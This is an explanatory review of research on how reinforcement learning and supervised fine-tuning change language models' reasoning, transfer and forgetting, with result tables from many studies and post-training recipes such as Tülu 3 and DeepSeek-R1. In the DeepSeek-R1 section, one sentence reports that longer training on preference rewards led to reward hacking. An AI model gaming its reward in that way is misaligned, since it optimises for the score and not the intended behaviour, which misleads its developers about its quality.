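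Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible response, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and tends to keep the more probable versions. Karan and Du found that, without any further training, it matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning when each had a single attempt. If this result held generally, it would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning selects among existing abilities.

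Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested sharpening on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model left its accuracy at 10.0% on the problems from 2022 to 2024. On those from 2025, accuracy rose to 13.8%, about the same as when the model always chose its most likely token. Sharpening also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that never reached an answer. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for the three base models they tried. A base model's most likely solutions are apparently often correct on moderately difficult problems, but much less often on hard ones.

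### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues then asked which of the trained model's choices produced its higher score. Their main experiment compares the two models' most likely next tokens for the same unfinished response. The base model samples the next token as usual if the two match, but if they differ, the trained model's token is added instead. Both models then continue from the extended response.

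With the trained model supplying only about 4% of the tokens, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model itself scored 19.3%, so the procedure recovered about 90.5% of the gain, calculated from unrounded scores. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a pair based on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method, on 120 AIME problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
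| Base model | 10.0% |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Starts with "Alright", then uses the base model's likeliest token where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Uses the trained model's token where the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Inserts "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Making the base model start with this word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. A single word can't teach mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had. The word probably leads the model towards a longer, more careful solution.

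The later tokens added another 5.2 points, a gain that is harder to explain. Using the base model's most likely tokens at the same places added much less, so the trained model's particular choices mattered. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings and pauses such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model much worse, because the rule interrupted reasoning whether or not it was sound.

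The base model's uncertainty reliably indicated where training had changed its predictions most. A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities ranked a strongly changed position above an ordinary one at least about 97% of the time. But resampling at those positions without the trained model didn't help, because the difficult part was choosing the right token.

Although only 4% of the tokens were borrowed, that came to about 250 per response, and each one influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards. The responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the trained model's average. A base model that needs 250 corrections in one solution still lacks something important, even if it can write the rest itself.

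Combining the models also kept more variety. The researchers sampled up to 512 attempts at each problem in a separate run, which gave slightly different single-attempt scores.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The base model again caught up with the trained model, but the combination solved more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Using the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest reached only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. The trained model had learned choices that were useful even on problems where it failed alone because its responses were less varied. A low pass@256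 after training therefore doesn't mean that training only made the model more consistent.

### Fewer paths or more

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, measured this loss of variety directly. They took 256 responses to each problem from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and grouped responses with similar text. Each group counted as one reasoning path. These are the average numbers of paths per problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter models:

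| Training | AIME 2024, correct paths | AIME 2024, wrong paths | AIME 2025, correct paths | AIME 2025, wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning removed many wrong paths but usually removed some correct ones too, which would explain why base models catch up. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces added correct paths and left most of the wrong ones in place. The model in the last row, from the ProRL series, kept its correct paths on AIME 2024 but lost half of them on AIME 2025, so longer training didn't reliably prevent the loss.

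The counts depend partly on accuracy. A model with more correct responses has more chances to produce different ones, so some of the increase after fine-tuning would occur even if the model had learned no new approaches. The fall in the number of different correct paths after reinforcement learning is more informative because it happened while correct responses became more common. The comparison is also limited because similar wording is only a rough sign of a similar method and the models had different training data.

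Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data set with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved more, 66.9% compared with 55.2%. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

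### Knowing how and knowing when

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for existing abilities inside the network. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's traces into between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step, based on the model's internal activity. For each kind, they then found a vector that, when added to the base model's activity, makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step.

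In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes all the text. Where the two models disagree about the next token, the software uses the trained model's activity to choose which kind of step should follow, then adds the matching vector. Unlike in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model contributes a kind of step rather than a particular word.

For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on three mathematics tests. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it recovered about 11%. The fairest comparison is between three models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B, shown here on MATH-500:

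| Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

For the models trained only with reinforcement learning, the hybrids added a vector at roughly 5–12% of tokens. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovered share in two of these models from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Using random vectors made the hybrids perform worse than the base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new kinds of step.

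The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. A small set of vectors could hardly contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base models must have supplied most of the mathematics. But the vectors were learned from the trained model's text and may have carried more than a signal to check or backtrack. The researchers acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also mean that the vectors were a poor way to reproduce those models' style.

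### Which findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what "new" means. Suppose a problem takes 20 decisions and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 16,384 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each decision to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. Selecting better among steps the base model could already take can therefore produce solutions it would almost never have found, so the results of Venhoff and colleagues are compatible with ProRL's gains on puzzles.

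The findings on distillation and the curriculum don't contradict those of Yue and colleagues either, because an outside teacher supplied solutions in both cases. The low pass@256 scores of trained models are also compatible with the token-borrowing results, because pass@256 measures whether a model solves a problem in any of 256 attempts of its own, while borrowing measures how useful its token choices are within another model's text.

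Two conflicts are harder to resolve. The first is over how much of the gain from reinforcement learning can be reproduced by sharpening. Karan and Du matched reinforcement learning this way, while Zhang and colleagues used the same method on MATH-500 and recovered only about a quarter of the gain or less. The result may depend on how much the trained model had improved. The second conflict is over whether base models reach their rare correct answers by valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions themselves but covered only a few dozen problems, while Wen and colleagues checked far more using a judging model, which can make mistakes. Selection still explains most of the measured gain on mathematics that a base model has seen often. The case for new abilities is strongest on unfamiliar puzzles, where the trained model stayed ahead no matter how many attempts the model it started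 from was given.

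## Do imitation and reinforcement learning differ in what transfers and what is forgotten?

Training a model on one kind of task can improve its performance on problems that the training didn't cover, but it can also make the model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most comparisons find that reinforcement learning leads to better transfer and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But in most of them the fine-tuning data came from another model, and in some it contained no reasoning, so the difference may come from the data rather than the method.

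### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. One task is a card game in which the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 works under the first rule and (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 under the second. In the other task, the model follows instructions through city streets, with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

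Each task had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, the researchers also switched the images from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned copy of the model and used the same amount of computation.

| Change in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
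| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every case, while fine-tuning reduced it, but these results have limits. The scores for new directions count single steps, and with image inputs neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The test in other cities had only 18 routes, so the loss from fine-tuning there was one route. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed 85% of the card games with new values.

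The fine-tuning data also made it easy to ignore the rule. Each response listed the cards, their values and a correct equation, without any reasoning about how to find the equation, and a king was always worth 10. Reinforcement learning used the same rule, but let the model try again after an error message. It improved the score under the new rule by 6 points when the model had ten attempts per game, but by only 0.5 points when the model had one.

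Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and error messages to the fine-tuning prompts. This didn't help, and they concluded that memorisation comes from supervised fine-tuning itself. But they didn't try varying the rule or adding reasoning traces.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did include traces. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, they had a larger Qwen3 model write solutions in its thinking or non-thinking mode and kept those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

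| Average of four tests | Base model | SFT, thinking mode | SFT, non-thinking mode | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Fine-tuning on mathematics improved other reasoning overall, but nearly all of the gain came from multiple-choice planning questions, where the base model scored only 10.7%. Performance on programming got worse. The clearest difference is in the last row, which covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

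Some of that loss probably reflects a change in habit rather than lost knowledge. On a test of telling facts from fabrications, the model that learned from thinking-mode traces scored 2.3%, far below what guessing between two labels would get, so it probably wasn't answering in the expected form. Its response to a request for a resignation email was full of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". In that response, 158 tokens had a different rank than in the base model, compared with 14 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

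Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models. In their main comparison, all nine fine-tuned models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved. However, seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from instruction-tuned versions, which could already do such tasks, while all six models trained with reinforcement learning started from base models, which had more room to improve. The controlled experiment avoids this problem, but it used a learning rate 50 times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, which could cause forgetting by itself.

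### Staying close to the starting point

The learning rate can't explain all of the difference in forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They used overlapping learning rates and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between scores on the new tasks and scores on six older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the older scores almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by lowering the older scores, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a large drop.

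The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the method. The best was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A curve based on this number accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Calculating the number requires no data from the old tasks, so developers can track it during training.

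Reinforcement learning tends to keep this number low because it trains the model on responses it already gives. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives correct response A 30% of the time and correct response B 10% of the time. Discarding the wrong responses leaves A at 75% and B at 25%, the same ratio as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original model. If a teacher always writes B, fine-tuning on its responses pushes B towards 100%. At 100%, the KL divergence from the original model is ln 10, or 2.30, compared with ln 2.5, or 0.92, for the 75/25 split. The proof uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the formula above, but in the image experiment both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

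Jiang and colleagues describe the same pull in terms of rewards. SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards only the response in the data set, with a reward of 1 divided by the probability the model gives that response. A response with a probability of 0.1 gets a reward of 10, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 1,000. Fine-tuning therefore pulls the model harder towards less familiar text.

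If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original answers, fine-tuning on the right data should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, the model could name any even digit for a picture of an even digit and any odd digit for a picture of an odd one, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set closest to the model's existing answers, and fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When they fine-tuned a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones was the same as with reinforcement learning.

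### Fresh data from the model itself

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. It compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The losses below are average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks the models weren't trained on. A negative loss is a gain.

| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
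|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Several features of GRPO could explain why it causes less forgetting than SFT. Removing its KL penalty made little difference in most cases. An older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group learned less but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an on-policy method using only correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong responses behaved like SFT. Learning from mistakes therefore doesn't explain the difference, and on-policy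 data is the best remaining explanation.

The training responses also have to be updated as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct responses that the same models had written before training, the models still forgot a lot. Fine-tuning on new responses, which the models wrote at the start of each pass through the data, matched the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's responses with little or no forgetting. A model's own correct responses are the closest possible target, but the experiment with fixed responses used at most five per prompt, and repeated training on such a small sample can push a model well past the distribution the sample came from. The measured KL divergence after training on the fixed responses was indeed large.

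KL divergence still doesn't fully explain forgetting. The correlation between the two was only 0.52 across the two smaller models that Chen and colleagues measured. After training on general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks with a divergence of 3.0 when it learned from its own old responses. When it learned from the larger model's responses, it lost less, 11.9 points, despite a higher divergence of 9.2.

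Chen and colleagues also point out that theory could have predicted less forgetting from SFT than from reinforcement learning. As Lambert explains, SFT learns from samples of the target distribution, so it spreads the model's probability over everything in the target. In a simulation where the model's distribution had a single peak, SFT did forget slightly less. When the distribution had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the first almost intact, while SFT took probability from the first. But reinforcement learning began to forget too when the new task was far enough from anything the model already did.

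### Changes to the weights

Rajani and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with reinforcement learning, then compared the weights. Reinforcement learning produced a small gain in mathematics and a slight loss on tests of knowledge, while SFT produced a larger gain and a larger loss. Under both methods, the weights that changed most were the attention weights that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. SFT made larger changes overall and also altered the middle feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The researchers suspected that these changes caused the loss of knowledge, but freezing parts of the model during training helped on one test and hurt on others.

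Another group had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. Their models stored weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit weights, performance was the same, but all the weights changed. In their image experiment, KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than the size of the weight changes did. The two methods change the weights differently, but nobody has shown that these differences cause the forgetting.

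### A proof about backtracking

The experiments so far leave open whether imitation could fail in principle. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that it can when every demonstration is a perfect solution. They treat a chain of thought as a walk through a graph:

- The walk starts at a fork with W branches, and the target is at the end of one of them.
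- Each branch is a row of K pairs of points. L parallel edges join the two points in a pair, and a single edge leads to the next pair.
- The model chooses each edge based only on the one it has just taken. After pretraining, it chooses among the available edges with equal probability.

If the model enters a wrong branch, it has to go all the way back to the fork. At each pair, one edge leads towards the fork and L edges lead into the branch again, so the pretrained model chooses correctly with probability only 1/(L + 1).

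SFT on shortest paths can't improve this probability, because the demonstrations never come back from a dead end. They do teach the model to keep going forward, so one wrong choice on the way back sends it to the end of the branch again. To escape, it needs about K right choices in a row. In RLVR, the model's own walks include dead ends, and the reward is 1 for reaching the target minus a penalty for the length of the walk. It therefore learns to return efficiently. The expected search times grow as

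$$\text{SFT: } \Theta\big(W L^{K}\big), \qquad \text{RLVR: } \Theta\big(W K\big)$$

where Θ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". With three branches, five parallel edges and ten pairs, these expressions come to about 29 million and 30.

The result depends heavily on the demonstrations. Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on walks from the RLVR model teaches efficient backtracking, so the exponential gap depends on whether the training data includes dead ends. DeepSeek-R1's traces, for instance, do include them, in the form of many abandoned attempts. The model in the proof also can't use the target to choose a branch, so it has to search. Its walks during reinforcement learning continue until they succeed, whereas a real model often fails a hard problem on every attempt and learns nothing from it.

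Copying a search can still go wrong in practice. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models trained with SFT to write out the steps for ruling out options in a puzzle. They reproduced the form of each step, but their verdicts didn't follow from the checks. Here too, off-policy data gave the models no practice in continuing from their own mistakes. Backtracking on Wei and Kim's graph only requires choosing an edge, but in a real puzzle the model also has to recognise that it has reached a dead end.

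### Fine-tuning that does transfer

If the data causes much of the difference, better data should reduce it. Lin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied the alignment tax, tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They varied the wording of the instructions, which, as Yu and colleagues explain, stops a model from depending on exact phrasing, and they included chains of thought in the responses. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly tries to close the gap in models that process images by filtering the fine-tuning data.

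The length of training also matters, but two studies found opposite patterns. Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long reasoning traces and found that performance in other subjects first fell, then recovered as training continued. A comparison that stops early can therefore underrate SFT. Huan and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes through their data, so they may have stopped during the decline.

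Using the card game with a changed rule, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that performance on unfamiliar problems rose early in SFT and then fell, and that later reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss. The early rise may come from learning the answer format, since Chu and colleagues found that the untuned Llama model's output was so rambling that reinforcement learning failed without prior fine-tuning.

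The two curves are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of transfer. In the card game, more training strengthens the habit of counting a king as 10, which the new rule forbids. Long traces contain habits, such as checking a result, that are useful in many subjects but may take longer to learn than the style of the text. Reinforcement learning can't repair every case of overfitting. When Chu and colleagues applied it to a navigation model whose accuracy under the new directions had fallen below 1%, the model didn't recover.

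### Comparisons with matched data

The table shows how much the fine-tuning data differed between these studies.

| Study | Model | Training task | Reasoning traces in SFT data? | SFT data on-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Llama, 11B | Card game, navigation | No | No |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3, 14B | Mathematics | Yes | No |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B | Mathematics, chemistry, tools | Yes, in mathematics | No, except in one comparison |
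| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, 1B to 8B | Instructions, knowledge, Countdown | Some worked responses | Both kinds |
| Wei and Kim | Simplified model in a proof | Paths on a graph | Shortest paths, then full searches | No |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | Small open models | Card game, Sokoban | With and without | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Open models of different strengths | Mainly mathematics | Yes, long ones | No |
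| Jin and colleagues | Llama, 11B, and Qwen, 7B | Card game | No | No |

None of the studies that found a large advantage for reinforcement learning gave SFT both reasoning traces and fresh on-policy data. Software faults also weakened the SFT baselines in some other published comparisons. The experiments with fresh responses and with the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning showed that much of the difference in forgetting disappears when the two methods train on more similar data. This finding is about accuracy on other tasks, not the variety of solutions to a single problem, which reinforcement learning often reduces.

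The evidence on transfer is more limited. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct sampled solutions, using the same prompts for both. On new problems of the kind used in training, GRPO was 10.9 percentage points more accurate on one set of prompts and 9.2 points on another. On unfamiliar problems, its lead was only 3.0 and 3.5 points respectively, and the uncertainty range for the 3.0-point lead was −2.5 to 8.5. When the researchers repeated the sampling and fine-tuning over several rounds, GRPO's lead was 7.7 points on familiar problems and 2.7 on unfamiliar ones. GRPO's clearest advantage was therefore on the kind of problem it had trained on, which doesn't fit the slogan about memorising and generalising.

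## How are the methods combined, and does the order matter?

Most developers fine-tune a model on examples before they apply reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some of the training problems, and fine-tuning is a quick way to get one. Training recipes have grown longer since InstructGPT, which used three stages. In many recipes from 2026, developers train several specialist models separately and then merge them into one.

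### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published the data, code and full recipe for post-training the Llama 3.1 base models, and gave RLVR its name. After collecting prompts, they trained in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts with responses, covering mathematics, code, conversation, safety and other skills. To see how much better the mathematics scores could get, the team first trained models on mathematics alone, then adjusted the general mixture to close the gap.
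2. DPO on about 354,000 comparisons between responses. The fine-tuned model wrote some of these responses, so the first stage supplied training data as well as starting weights.
3. RLVR on GSM8K, MATH and instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

The table gives scores after each stage for the smallest and largest models. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's responses to another model's.

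| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 405B, SFT | 405B, DPO | 405B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO produced most of the small model's improvement after fine-tuning, even in mathematics. It lowered the largest model's MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. RLVR left the 70-billion-parameter model's average over all tests unchanged at 76.2. Reinforcement learning was a final refinement in this recipe, and it improved results far less than it did for reasoning models a few months later.

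### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the main stage. R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning first, reasoned well but was hard to read, so the company used its output as raw material and started again from the same base model. R1 went through four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a first set of long reasoning traces in a conversational style. They included traces from R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. DeepSeek's paper puts their number in the thousands, while Lambert's textbook says more than 100,000.
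2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with the added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek later used to train its smaller students. The model from stage 2 wrote the reasoning traces.
4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of checked answers and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. This stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

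*DeepSeek-R1* gives the scores after every stage. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
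| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training on the first examples made the model much better at following instructions than R1-Zero, but its AIME score was 19 points lower, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered 15 of those points. Stage 3 helped most with code editing, because its data included software engineering, and stage 4 mainly made the responses more appealing to judges.

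R1 never matched R1-Zero's scores on CNMO or GPQA Diamond. Training R1 for readable reasoning and broader skills may have somewhat reduced its accuracy on hard problems, but the two models' training differed in too many ways to be sure.

### Fine-tuning first or both at once

Some researchers have tried to merge fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one stage, so that the model learns from a teacher's solutions to problems it can't solve and from its own attempts at the rest. LUFFY, for example, puts a teacher's solutions into the same groups as the model's own responses during GRPO. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the hardest problems, while SRFT adds the two methods' losses together in every batch. Prefix-RFT lets the model finish a solution that the teacher began, and HPT switches to fine-tuning whenever all the model's attempts at a problem fail.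 The papers that introduced these methods reported better results than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these comparisons relied on weak baselines, mostly because of two software bugs.

The more serious fault entered DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, in September 2024. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into parts, adds up the corrections from all of them and then updates the weights once. If developers also kept the optimizer, which applies the corrections, in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU, the optimizer received only the corrections from the first part, and no error message appeared.

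The other fault was that OpenRLHF and some other programs averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged the results. A part with 100 response tokens therefore counted as much as a part with 900, which gave each token in the shorter part five times the influence it should have had.

Fixing the DeepSpeed fault raised the fine-tuned model's average on six tests from 48.3 to 53.4. Fixing only the averaging raised it to 49.1, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. Training with a separate program that had neither fault gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the corrected figure is right. The blended methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so its fault lowered only the scores of the baselines they were compared with. SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. Its developers used a tenth of the usual learning rate and a larger batch size, which lowered its score by about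 5.5 points.

The table compares the corrected baselines with the blends. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves and took the other blends' scores from the papers that introduced them. The "other subjects" are science and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
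| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

With Qwen, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat the best blend in mathematics by 3.8 points, but SRFT scored higher in the other subjects, 62.5 to 59.9. Reinforcement learning also repaired some damage from the fine-tuning stage. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test, the model scored 24.6% after fine-tuning, no better than guessing, and 40.6% after reinforcement learning.

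The 22-point lead with Llama probably overstates the difference, because HPT's score comes from its own paper, which used a simpler prompt template. But LUFFY and ReLIFT did even worse in the new runs, perhaps because they learned little from most of their attempts. Judging by training rewards, Llama began reinforcement learning after fine-tuning with about 60% of its answers correct, while the blends started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps.

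The two-stage order also used about half as much computation as LUFFY when it included only 50 steps of reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate, and Qwen still averaged 55.6 in mathematics. The study covers two models trained only on mathematics. A blend might still help if developers applied it after proper fine-tuning.

### Choosing where reinforcement learning starts

If fine-tuning comes first, the version with the highest score may not be the best one to continue with reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

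Too much repetition was one cause. Eight passes through the same examples gave a higher score than two passes before reinforcement learning, but a lower one afterwards. For Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuning substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. Some repetition helped, as two passes through half the examples usually worked better than one pass through all of them. Choosing the shortest traces was another cause. Mistral-NeMo-12B learned from them quickly, but then gained less from reinforcement learning than it did after training on a random selection.

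Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final result. One is the model's loss on reasoning traces it hasn't trained on, which rises when the model starts to memorise its training examples. The other is pass@k with a large k, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes finds it.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals on logic puzzles. One variant of fine-tuning trained the model only on tokens to which it already assigned a high probability. This variant gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the highest score before reinforcement learning and the lowest afterwards.

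They argue that ordinary fine-tuning spends effort on text the model will never write when it practises alone. Their method, PEAR, gives each token a weight based on how likely the model is to write the rest of the trace:

$$G_t = \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{model}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here y with the subscript <j stands for the tokens before token j, and the source is whichever model wrote the trace. If the source would continue a certain way 72% of the time and the model being trained 3.6% of the time, the token before that continuation gets a weight of 0.05, so it has little influence. In practice, the researchers limit the size of the weights to keep training stable.

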